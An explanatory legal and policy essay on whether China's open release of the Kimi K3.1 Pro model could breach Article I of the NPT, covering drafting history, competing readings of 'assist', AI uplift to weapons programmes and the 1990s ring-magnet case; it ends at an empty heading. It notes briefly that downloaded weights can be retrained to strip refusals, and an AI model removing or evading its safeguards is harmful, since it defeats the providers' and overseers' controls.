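# Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Release of Capable AI Models

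## What Article I says, whom it binds, and how AI models are released

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and now has about 190 member states. Article I forbids the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including China, from helping any other country get nuclear weapons. In early November 2026 a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, posted its flagship AI model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for others to run on their own machines (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Engineers in any country that is working on a nuclear weapon can download it.

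The model is a commercial product, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes it for coding, 3D modelling and financial research. But a general model that is good enough at physics and engineering could help a weapons programme even if its maker did not intend that. If a download like this one saved such a programme a year of work, would China have broken Article I?

Governments have not settled the matter. The treaty's members review it every five years, and their 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) notes that the conference also did not address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. An answer therefore has to come from the treaty's wording and from what the five nuclear-weapon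 states have done and tolerated since 1970.

### Two undertakings in one sentence

Article I, as published in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, is a single sentence in two halves separated by a semicolon. In the first half, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". In the second half, the assistance clause, it undertakes "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or otherwise acquire such weapons.

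The ban on transfer covers warheads and the power to fire them, whether the recipient is an ally, a terrorist group or another nuclear-weapon state. The assistance clause covers conduct and doesn't list forbidden goods, so training, money, drawings, a machine tool or a piece of software could all in principle fall under it. But it applies only to help given to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Read literally, it leaves out American help with British warheads and help to a terrorist group without state backing.

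An AI model is not a nuclear weapon, and having a copy of the model gives nobody control over a warhead. The ban on transfer therefore does not apply, and the case against a release has to rest on the assistance clause alone. It is debatable how much help counts as assistance and whether the helper has to intend it. Even the ban on transfer, which has had far more attention, is partly unsettled. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, examined whether it permits the stationing of American nuclear weapons in Europe and of Russian ones in Belarus. Hood found that the rules of treaty interpretation could settle only one of the four practices at issue. Under those rules, no nuclear-weapon state may hand over its weapons in wartime, because the treaty continues to apply in war. On the other three practices, the text, the negotiating history and 57 years of practice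 all supported more than one reading.

The NPT binds only states, so Moonshot has no obligations under it. Moonshot's release matters under Article I only if the Chinese state is in some way responsible for it. That depends partly on attribution, the rules for when the conduct of a person or company counts as an act of a state.

### Five states and everyone else

Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, which Article IX defines as states that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested a device in 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. Because that date has passed, no other country can qualify, even if it builds nuclear weapons.

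Four more countries have nuclear weapons today. India first tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. The treaty counts all four as non-nuclear-weapon states. Article I's assistance clause covers help to "any" non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined, because the clause omits the words "Party to the Treaty" that Article II includes. So the five may not give such help to India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined, or to North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* explains that a country with nuclear weapons would have to dismantle them before joining the treaty as it stands. South Africa did so before it acceded in 1991.

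The definition also limits who owes the duty. If a developer in Canada, Germany or India published the same file as Moonshot, Article I would not apply, because none of those countries is a nuclear-weapon state under it.

The rest of the treaty spreads obligations more widely:

- Article II is the counterpart of Article I: non-nuclear-weapon members promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them.
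- Article III requires those members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear material, and forbids every member to supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under the same inspections.
- Article IV preserves the right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses, within the limits of Articles I and II.
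- Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

Articles II and IV bear directly on AI. A member state that downloaded a model to build a bomb could well breach Article II, regardless of how one judged the country the model came from. Article IV requires members to spread nuclear science, so it is hard to argue that doing so is suspect in itself.

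### Who checks

No one officially decides whether a state has broken Article I. Squassoni (2006), in *NPT Compliance Issues*, a briefing for the US Congress, pointed out that the treaty contains no method for assessing compliance, no way to resolve a dispute about it and no procedure to follow after a breach. Inspections under Article III track nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states. They do not cover what the five nuclear-weapon states may have given away, and the IAEA's legal authority is limited to its inspection agreements. Even after Libyan officials handed over documents proving that the country had sought nuclear weapons, the IAEA's board found only that Libya had broken its inspection agreement.

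A court is unlikely to step in either, because the treaty has no clause that sends disputes to one, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. That leaves the UN Security Council, but the five countries that Article I binds are its permanent members, and each has a veto.

Individual governments do accuse others of violations. In 2017, for instance, the US State Department declared that North Korea had violated Article II. But this is one party's opinion of another. According to Hiroshima for Peace, neither the United Nations nor any other international organisation had officially reported a breach of Article I or Article II as of 2020. The lack of reports is at least as likely to be due to no organisation having the job of reporting breaches as to good behaviour, and it is weak evidence that a given kind of help is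 lawful.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on enormous quantities of text and other data. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

With a hosted model, the developer or another provider keeps the file and runs it on its own computers. Users send questions and get answers over the internet. Because everything passes through the provider's machines, the provider can keep records, refuse certain customers and close accounts. It can also run a classifier, a second program that scans conversations and flags or blocks those on a forbidden subject. These measures can fail, but the provider can act soon after it discovers a problem.

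With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses that users can retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals, and that nobody can contain it after release. If the developer later learns that the model has a dangerous capability, it can stop offering the download but cannot recall the copies people already have.

The same model can be both. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights some ten days later. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site IThome, reports that by then a public ranking of AI agents had drawn on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used the model for real tasks. The article also cautions that being able to download the model doesn't mean being able to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters,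 and the full file takes up about 5.6 terabytes. Even a compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can handle. That keeps out hobbyists and probably most small criminal groups, but it would not keep out governments, which are the subject of the assistance clause.

Open release is also common in the countries that Article I binds. In 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, named seven developers that had published the weights of at least some of their models: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI. Five are American, Stability AI is British and Mistral is French. Together with Moonshot, which is Chinese, they come from four of the five nuclear-weapon states.

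### What knowledge contributes to a bomb

A weapons programme could use a model in several ways, some more worrying than others. The simplest is repetition, where the model restates what is already in textbooks and published papers, faster than a user could find it in a library and as often as the user asks. A model can also assemble knowledge by combining facts from scattered public documents, each harmless alone, into a conclusion that none of them contains. Or it can solve a problem that has no published answer. How worrying each use is depends on uplift, meaning how much the model improves a user's chance or speed of success over what books, the internet and experts already offer. Repetition usually gives the least uplift.

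*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) covers the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants. The experts consulted for it worried most that a model might piece together the public record on these subjects, which is so large and technical that few people could use it unaided. A model might even fill in passages that officials had redacted. Some of the experts replied that sifting large amounts of data is nothing new, and that it was uncertain how much extra help the latest models gave. Neither view necessarily applies to weapons work, where governments have kept much more of the record secret.

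The main source on problem-solving is Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). They argue that developers will produce weapons-relevant skill without trying to. No company earns money from a bomb-design program, but every company wants a model that is good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability carries over to weapons design. In their worst case, leading models could rival a whole weapon-design team within a few years. Models have become much more capable since the paper was published.

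But getting the fissile material for a bomb has always been harder than designing one. This material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and producing it takes large plants, specialised equipment and people with experience running them. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, likewise says that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have traditionally depended on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. Case Lackner and Kara, who work with the same centre, write that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude device using public information, so its main bottleneck is getting the material.

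States, by contrast, have land, budgets, universities and decades to work, so they can try to make fissile material instead of stealing it. According to Allison and Herzog, states have been held back because the material is hard to get and the plants are big enough for satellites and inspectors to find. The last stage, turning the material into a weapon, can take place in small laboratories and is much harder to detect. If models could teach tacit knowledge, which people normally gain only by doing a job, they might therefore help a state make the material as well as design the weapon.

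Allison and Herzog turn this into a simple index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a would-be nuclear state's ability to stay hidden at time t and D is everyone else's ability to detect it. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, well in favour of detection. P then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, as commercial technology tends to. D rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Once P exceeds D, a state that hides its work is more likely than not to go undetected. The index helps show why timing matters, but its starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog call it a heuristic, not a forecast.

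Allison and Herzog also discuss a sceptical view, which they attribute to the political scientist Montgomery, that states often struggle to absorb new technology and that complexity and weak institutions have slowed nuclear programmes before. They answer that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who are good at using it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. The comparison is limited because Ukraine's hobbyists could buy their parts, while nobody can order enriched uranium online. A model might shorten the years a state spends learning to make fissile material, but the state would still have to build the plants in secret.

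## How the assistance clause was drafted and how it can be read

Whether saving a weapons programme some of those years would breach Article I depends on the article's wording. American and Soviet diplomats settled that wording in late 1966, mostly while arguing about a different issue.

### From the Irish resolution to the final text

Ireland started the campaign for a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in 1958. According to Sokolski, in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, the worry at the time was more that the United States would give bombs to West Germany and its other NATO allies than that hostile states would learn to build them. In 1960 Ireland widened its proposal, asking the nuclear powers to also stop sharing the information needed to make weapons.

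The Irish nearly left that addition out a year later. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a diplomat's confidential report to Dublin, records that they added it back only in the final text of 29 November 1961. The only reason it gives is that the previous year's resolution had contained the idea. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December without a vote, a procedure the Irish had suggested because France would otherwise have abstained. The resolution called for a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to transmit "the information necessary for their manufacture" to states without nuclear weapons.

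Both superpowers proposed full drafts in 1965. The United Nations' *Report of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament* (1965) reproduces the American draft, which dealt with assistance in a single line: nuclear states would not "assist any non-nuclear State in the manufacture of nuclear weapons". It did not mention information. The Soviet Union's *U.S.S.R. Draft Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1965), which followed five weeks later, barred help with making, preparing to make or testing weapons. It also barred sending non-nuclear states any "manufacturing, research or other information or documentation" that they could use to make or use such weapons. That wording would have covered any information that could serve a weapons programme, regardless of the sender's intent. If it had survived, the case against releasing a capable AI model would be much easier to make.

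The United States then proposed amendments on 22 March 1966, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament* (1966). They took up the Soviet points about preparations and testing and added a ban on encouragement and inducement. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Shaker (1980), a member of Egypt's delegation to the talks, traces those two ideas to the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, whose members promised to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" such tests. The Soviet draft of 1965 had also banned "support, encouragement or inducement", so both sides wanted such a ban.

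In July 1966 the Americans tried out a shorter text on the Soviet delegate. Timerbaev, who was on the Soviet negotiating team, reports in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that this text put all three verbs into one clause and left out preparations, testing and information. A joint working group met through the autumn, usually in the American delegate's hotel room in New York, and had agreed on Articles I and II by December. The two governments presented the articles to the other negotiators in Geneva on 24 August 1967, and the wording went into the treaty unchanged.

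Nearly everything Timerbaev reports from those months concerns the other half of Article I. Washington had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear-armed vessels that NATO members would run together, and Moscow was determined to keep West Germany from having any control over it. The three verbs caused hardly any dispute. The cases of nuclear help that diplomats knew about were also simpler than a worldwide release, because in each case one country chose to help one other. Selezneva writes in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that the Soviet Union had promised to help China get a bomb before the two fell out. France was assisting Israel, and Norway had sold Israel heavy water for its reactor.

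Timerbaev does not explain why the explicit ban on information disappeared. Perhaps "not in any way" looked broad enough to replace a list, or the negotiators preferred not to forbid information. The first explanation is more likely, since the Soviet side was pressing for a strict text and the Irish resolution already covered information. But an interpreter can't simply restore words that the negotiators took out. When they removed the list, they also removed the idea that information is forbidden as soon as it is usable in a weapon.

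In September 1967 Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed requiring each nuclear-weapon state to ensure that no person or company under its jurisdiction took part in anything Article I prohibits. Both superpowers refused. Shaker recounts that the Soviet delegate said the articles already covered every possible recipient, including private ones, which did not fully address the concern about private suppliers. The American delegate said that US law kept work on nuclear weapons under government control, so only governments' promises mattered. The American answer was a fair description of the 1960s, but it does not fit an industry in which private companies build and publish models that may be good at weapons physics. It also leaves open when a state is responsible for a company's actions.

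Egypt's other amendment would have barred non-nuclear states from helping each other get weapons. The superpowers refused that too, though both said such help would break the treaty anyway. Shaker thought this assurance could not replace a written ban and called the gap dangerous. Timerbaev, writing two decades later, reported a wide consensus that non-nuclear members have a "silent" obligation not to assist. So although Article I does not bind Canada or Germany, neither could safely assume it may help a weapons programme.

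The promise of scientific exchange in Article IV came last. The 1965 drafts had nothing like it. Non-nuclear states feared that the treaty would cut them off from civilian technology, and Mexico proposed specific ideas for an article in March 1967, three months after the superpowers had settled Article I. Negotiators then changed Article IV several times to satisfy non-nuclear states, but they left Articles I and II as they were, including the assistance clause in Article I. The only link between that clause and the new promise is a phrase in Article IV requiring peaceful nuclear activity to conform with Articles I and II.

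### The rules of interpretation

Lawyers interpret treaties by rules set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and states generally accept those rules as binding. An interpreter starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and the other articles. The interpreter also considers subsequent practice and any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means. The interpreter turns to the drafting record last, to confirm a meaning or to settle one that is still unclear.

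Hood explains that the drafting record can be used only where it shows an understanding that all the negotiating states shared. A paper that one or two governments wrote counts only if the others also had it, and one government's private hopes do not count. Much of the history above fails that test. The American text of July 1966 went from one delegate to another on a personal basis, and other countries had no part in the hotel-room talks. That text and those talks are good evidence of why the words are there but weak legal evidence of what they mean. The drafts and debates before the full committee in Geneva carry more weight.

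### What counts as assistance, and to whom

The words "in any way" put no limit on the form assistance takes, so knowledge can count as well as machines. Germany and Libya have both spoken as if it does. Hood quotes Germany's assurance in 1995 that it had never received nuclear "know how for military purposes", and Libya's demand in 2005 that the nuclear-weapon states export know-how only for peaceful purposes. Those are the views of only two governments, but it would be hard to argue that only hardware counts, given that wording and a founding resolution that covered information.

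The clause sets no minimum amount of help, but on every reading the help has to make some difference. If a model only repeats a textbook that a programme's engineers already own, its release has not assisted them in any ordinary sense.

The other two verbs, "encourage" and "induce", concern a state's decision to seek weapons more than its ability to make them. A government might encourage a neighbour's bomb programme by promising diplomatic cover, or induce it with money. Releasing an AI model normally does neither, so the relevant verb is "assist".

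It is less clear whether a particular state has to receive the help. The clause prohibits assisting "any non-nuclear-weapon State". This could mean that a particular state must receive the help, though it doesn't matter which. The grammar supports this reading, because we usually speak of assisting someone to do something when they are already trying to do it. But "any" could also cover help offered to every state at once. On the narrower reading, a government could put a weapon blueprint on a public website and claim that it had assisted nobody in particular, although every programme in the world now had it. Few parties would accept that claim, and the treaty's purpose counts against it.

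Whichever view is right, the recipient has to be a state. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, has a very similar clause, but its members may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what that treaty prohibits. "Anyone" includes companies, terrorist groups and the nuclear-weapon states. The later treaty can't widen the older one, since none of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined it, but it shows that broader wording was available. In 2004, the UN Security Council separately forbade all states to support terrorist groups' efforts to get nuclear weapons.

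Shaker treats Article II's ban on seeking or receiving assistance as the counterpart of Article I's ban on giving it. But a state could breach Article II by downloading a model to design a bomb without anyone having breached Article I by supplying the model. A spy who copies a laboratory's papers may get much help from them, but we would not say that the laboratory assisted him. The recipient's breach depends on why it wanted the material, which the supplier may not have known.

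### How close the link must be, and what the helper must know

Article I prohibits helping a state "to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but manufacture could be taken to begin early or late in a long process. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's representative, described that process to the other delegates as a chain running from research and planning, through the building of plants, to decisions that plainly point to a weapon. She argued that banning only the last link would do too little, while banning the first would mean policing the thoughts of politicians and laboratory scientists, so she asked for a point in between. The superpowers dropped the reference to preparations from their drafts and never defined manufacture.

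The closest thing to a definition came from William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, in testimony to the Senate. He said that evidence that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype or making parts that have no other use would count as manufacture, but enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under inspection would not. Timerbaev writes that nobody challenged these criteria. However, they concern the purpose of the state doing the building and do not settle what its supplier has to know or want.

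Because the final text does not mention preparations, Shaker thought it possible to conclude that a nuclear-weapon state may help with activities that do not amount to manufacture. Most of what a general AI model does, such as teaching physics or writing simulation code, would then fall outside the clause. Shaker's conclusion is open to doubt. Someone who trains a bomb's designers helps to manufacture the bomb in an ordinary sense, even if the training comes years earlier. American and Soviet negotiators may also have cut the word only to shorten the text, not to permit such help.

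Shaker also warned against reading "assistance" too widely. Almost any nuclear help is potentially useful to a weapons programme, so a wide reading could rule out peaceful cooperation altogether. His answer was to rely on inspections. If the IAEA checks that a reactor and its fuel stay in civilian use, the supplier has good evidence that its help went to a peaceful purpose. This works reasonably well for reactors, but there is no counterpart for AI, because no inspector checks what a government does with a model it has downloaded. Governments later disagreed about how far an indirect benefit counts as assistance, when they argued over American nuclear trade with India.

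The clause does not specify the helper's state of mind, and "in any way" describes only the means of assistance. One argument for requiring intent is that lawyers often read a word in the light of the words beside it, and it is difficult to "encourage" or "induce" someone by accident. But "assist" does not imply intent in ordinary speech, where even fog can assist a prison escape.

The United States has taken a fairly demanding position. In *NPT Article IV*, a speech to the 2005 review conference, the State Department official Ford (2005) maintained that Article I requires nuclear-weapon states to have "comprehensive and effective export controls", and that supplier countries should "verify the intent of each of their potential clients" so as not to risk violating it. If that is correct, the clause imposes something close to a due diligence duty, and a government could violate it by failing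 to check a customer's intent, even without knowing that the customer wants a bomb. But Ford was speaking for one government during a dispute about Iran. He also had identifiable customers for nuclear technology in mind, and nobody can check the intent of every person who downloads an AI model.

### Three readings

On the narrowest reading, a nuclear-weapon state breaches the clause only when it means to help a weapons programme that it knows about. This reading fits the Soviet promise to China very well, matches the neighbouring verbs "encourage" and "induce", and leaves scientists free to publish and teach. But it would also excuse a government that sold a bomb programme everything it asked for, knowing what the goods were for but caring only about the money. States that promised not to assist "in any way" are very unlikely to have meant to allow that.

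At the other extreme, the clause can be read to mean that any act that in fact helps a non-nuclear-weapon state get the bomb is a breach, whatever the helper knew or wanted. This reading takes "in any way" literally. It also fits the UN General Assembly's 1965 request for a treaty "void of any loop-holes", and a bomb is just as dangerous if the help was accidental. But it would put France in breach if a French university taught reactor physics to a student who joined a secret weapons programme ten years later. Every nuclear-weapon state would have been breaking the treaty more or less continuously since it joined. The parties evidently did not think so, because their first review conference, in 1975, agreed by consensus that all of them had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II. Yugoslavia complained that the conference document did not reflect the debate, but did not block it.

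A reading between these two is that a state is in breach if it gives assistance knowing that it will go towards a weapon, whether or not the state wants that result. General international law has a similar rule. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. A knowledge test covers the seller who doesn't care but not the university. Critics can fairly reply that the treaty doesn't mention knowledge, and that the test gives governments a reason not to find out how their assistance will be used. Ford's demand that suppliers check their clients suggests one fix, which is to treat a government that avoids finding out as if it had known.

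It is harder to determine exactly what a government has to know. A government might be almost certain that some weapons programme will use a model that millions of people can download, but not know which programme. This question did not arise in the cases the negotiators had in mind, because the supplier always knew who the customer was.

People choose between these readings partly according to which of the treaty's articles they start from. Sokolski distinguishes an older view, which puts Articles I and II above everything else, from one that starts with the later articles and treats access to civilian technology as what the non-nuclear states received in return for joining. Someone who holds the older view will accept that exchange must be restricted whenever it might help a weapons programme. Ford argued along these lines in 2005, saying that Article IV compels no state to share any particular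 technology and that suppliers should withhold whatever would "encourage or facilitate proliferation". Sokolski concedes, however, that most of those who finished the treaty in 1968 took the other view, and for them a reading of Article I that severely restricted science would have broken the bargain.

Knowing help is the most defensible of the three readings, because it gives effect to both "in any way" and Article IV. If only purposeful help counts, an ordinary commercial release of an AI model is lawful unless a government is using it as cover for such help. If any actual help counts, whether the release is lawful depends on how much the model helped. If knowledge is the test, the most important evidence would be what the government knew before the release about the model and its likely users.

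### How an ambiguity in Article I can last

The parties are unlikely to choose between readings soon. Hood's study of nuclear sharing, the stationing of American weapons with NATO allies and of Russian ones in Belarus, shows how long they can leave a question about this same sentence open. That dispute is over the words "transfer" and "control", which are deliberately vague because American negotiators wanted wording that would satisfy the Soviet Union and still leave NATO's arrangements alone.

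In April 1967 American officials gave the Soviet side their written interpretation of the text, and they also told their NATO allies how they read it. They did not tell other states until July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat later confirmed that Sweden had signed without knowing the American view. Moscow neither endorsed nor publicly opposed that view. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet delegate said only that his government would not be bound by one side's interpretation, and Foster accepted this.

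The argument continued at successive review conferences. Peru and Sri Lanka raised doubts in 1985, Egypt and Tanzania called Article I unclear in 1995, and Iran alleged a clear violation in 2015. A state's reading of Article I can evidently change with its interests. Russia called NATO's practice a "blatant violation" in 2015, but when it moved nuclear weapons into Belarus in 2023, it defended the move by pointing out that the Americans had been doing the same for decades.

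Many states have regularly protested against nuclear sharing, so NATO's members cannot claim that everyone consented to it. The release of AI models has drawn no regular protest. In treaty interpretation, silence can count as agreement, but only if the circumstances called for a reaction. Governments have had only a few years to react to AI models, the publishers are mostly companies, and a state that suspected a rival's weapons programme of using a particular model would find it very hard to prove. Governments' silence so far is therefore poor evidence that they consider such releases lawful. It will become better evidence if more capable models keep appearing and states still do not object.

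### The 2026 Review Conference

The review conference of April and May 2026 was the obvious place for the parties to address how Article I applies to AI. A final document that a review conference adopts by consensus can count as a later agreement about the treaty's meaning, if it expresses agreement in substance. Like the 2015 and 2022 conferences, the 2026 conference adopted no such document, and the Arms Control Association noted that it did not address AI's link to nuclear weapons. The parties therefore have no agreed statement on whether Article I covers AI.

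A speech or working paper that made the connection would not have changed this by itself, because it would have shown only what one government thought. A draft that the conference did not adopt does not count as an agreement between the parties either, however many versions its president circulated. Drafts and speeches can help to show subsequent practice, but Hood stresses that such practice has to be "concordant, common and consistent" over time, which one meeting could not establish.

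The promises nuclear-weapon states have made about AI address the danger of machines launching existing weapons, while Article I is about other states getting new ones. In a working paper for the 2022 conference, the United States, the United Kingdom and France undertook to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise and still allow the release of a model that helps a foreign weapons programme.

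The failure to agree has a limited legal effect. Article I binds the five nuclear-weapon states as before, and the consensus documents of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 keep whatever weight they had. The 2000 and 2010 documents only reaffirmed the parties' commitment to Articles I and II, without explaining them. The absence of a rule on AI does not amount to permission either. American officials told their allies in 1967 that the treaty deals only with what it prohibits. On that view, a release is already unlawful if it amounts to assistance, and otherwise needs no approval.

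The parties could still settle the meaning by consensus at their next review conference, which is not due until about 2031. Otherwise they would have to amend the treaty, and Article VIII lets each of the five nuclear-weapon states veto an amendment.

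## China's ring-magnet sale to Pakistan: when a state answers for a company

In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan thousands of magnets of a kind used in machines that enrich uranium. China had joined the NPT in March 1992, so Article I already bound it, and Pakistan counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state. When the sale became public, the US and Chinese governments argued for months, largely about whether China's leaders had known of it. Whether their knowledge matters under Article I depends on when a state is responsible for what a company does.

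### What the company sold and what Beijing said

The Washington Times revealed the sale in February 1996, citing American intelligence reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written that September, reports that about 5,000 magnets went to Pakistan in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995, for roughly $70,000. The buyer was the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, which had an enrichment plant that the IAEA did not inspect. The report names the seller as the China National Nuclear Corporation, which was directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, a reprint of a later congressional report, names a subsidiary of that corporation instead.

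China had reportedly given Pakistan much more than magnets in the 1980s, including a bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. Those transfers could not have broken Article I, because China had not yet joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, published in May 1996, pointed out that magnets like those China sold go into stereos and windscreen wipers, and that American officials tacitly admitted Pakistan could make its own.

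Beijing never gave a full account of the sale. Vice foreign minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny it but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". Chinese negotiators would neither confirm nor deny it, and said any such deal would have been routine and unlikely to interest top officials. Senior policymakers assured Washington that they had been unaware of the sale, which, if true, gave Li little basis for calling it peaceful.

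The negotiators also made the legal argument that ring magnets were not on the "trigger list" of equipment that suppliers had agreed to export only under inspection, as Article III requires. The Americans accepted this, but replied that the spirit of the treaty ruled out anything that would help a non-nuclear state develop nuclear weapons. They could have relied on the treaty's wording, because a part doesn't have to be rare or specially designed to help "in any way". The Americans objected to cheap parts that Pakistan could probably have made itself, which also suggests that the threshold for assistance is low when the buyer is a known weapons laboratory.

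### Why Washington did not impose sanctions

The main legal question in Washington arose under an American statute, not the NPT. The statute required sanctions if China had "willfully aided or abetted" another country's effort to get nuclear weapons. In late February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, suspend new lending for deals in China for a month while he looked for more evidence.

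The administration was divided over whether Chinese officials had approved the sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, CIA director John Deutch reportedly told a White House meeting that officials at some level probably had, and Defense Secretary William Perry took the same side. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative's office said there was no solid proof. Those offices also had an interest in promoting trade with China, and Boeing and Westinghouse had warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their business there. Christopher wanted Beijing's support for peace talks on Korea, and relations were already bad because China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan.

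On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. It cited new Chinese commitments and a lack of evidence that the Chinese government had willfully helped Pakistan's programme. According to the Los Angeles Times, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had ample evidence that a government-owned company sold the magnets, but no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew.

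This is weak evidence that the sale was lawful under Article I. The American statute required willfulness, and the officials who applied it had strong political reasons not to find a violation. They seldom found one in other cases either. In April 1997, *Proliferation*, from a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, listed ten reported Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran, most of them related to missiles or chemical weapons. Washington had imposed sanctions over only one, a transfer of missile parts.

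### The pledge of May 1996

On 11 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman stated China's public commitment in one sentence: "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities," meaning those outside IAEA inspection. American officials said China had also agreed not to sell ring magnets and to hold talks on export controls. The Chinese statement did not mention magnets or sensitive technology in general, and American officials reportedly said that China had refused repeated requests to make the broader promises in public.

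The pledge is wider than the assistance clause in one respect, since it covers any help to an uninspected plant, even one that only makes electricity. But it left China free to supply inspected facilities in a country such as Iran, which had joined the treaty and which Washington suspected of wanting a bomb. China also never conceded that Article I had obliged it to stop the magnet sales, so the pledge doesn't show what China thought the treaty already required.

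Suspicions continued in October 1996, when the press reported that China had sold Pakistan an industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment for a nuclear facility. The State Department said it did not conclude that China had broken its promise. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, updated in 2015, notes that US intelligence still called China the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996.

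The more lasting change was in Chinese law. Beijing issued regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997 and on dual-use nuclear goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, in June 1998. China therefore had no such regulations for dual-use nuclear goods when the company shipped the magnets. Even after the new regulations, people still disagreed about how much the government knew of what companies were exporting. In 2004 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that Chinese companies were still involved in Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes, "in some cases" without the government's knowledge. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified documents, suggested that the magnet sale may have been an example of Beijing losing control of events as its market economy grew more complex.

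### What American compliance reports said about Article I

*Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's report to Congress for 1995, stated that China had helped Pakistan develop nuclear explosives before joining the NPT and "may have continued" to assist its uninspected nuclear programme afterwards. It did not mention the magnets or Article I, and it made no formal finding about China under the NPT, although it found that Iraq had violated Article II and that North Korea had not met its obligations under Article III.

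In a report that it described as its first to specify NPT violations article by article, the U.S. Department of State (2005) wrote that the United States "remains concerned" about China's export controls and its compliance with Article I. It expressed only concern about China, but declared that Iran, Libya, North Korea and Iraq under Saddam Hussein had not complied with Article II. It also conceded that neither the treaty nor its drafting record gives criteria for deciding when a nuclear-weapon state has "assisted" another country. The NPT part of the 2023 report assessed Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not China (U.S. Department of State, 2023).

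In these reports, the United States, which had the most evidence about the magnets, neither formally found that the sale broke Article I nor cleared China. The reports do treat Chinese export controls as relevant to Article I, which suggests that Washington thought Beijing had some responsibility for its companies.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

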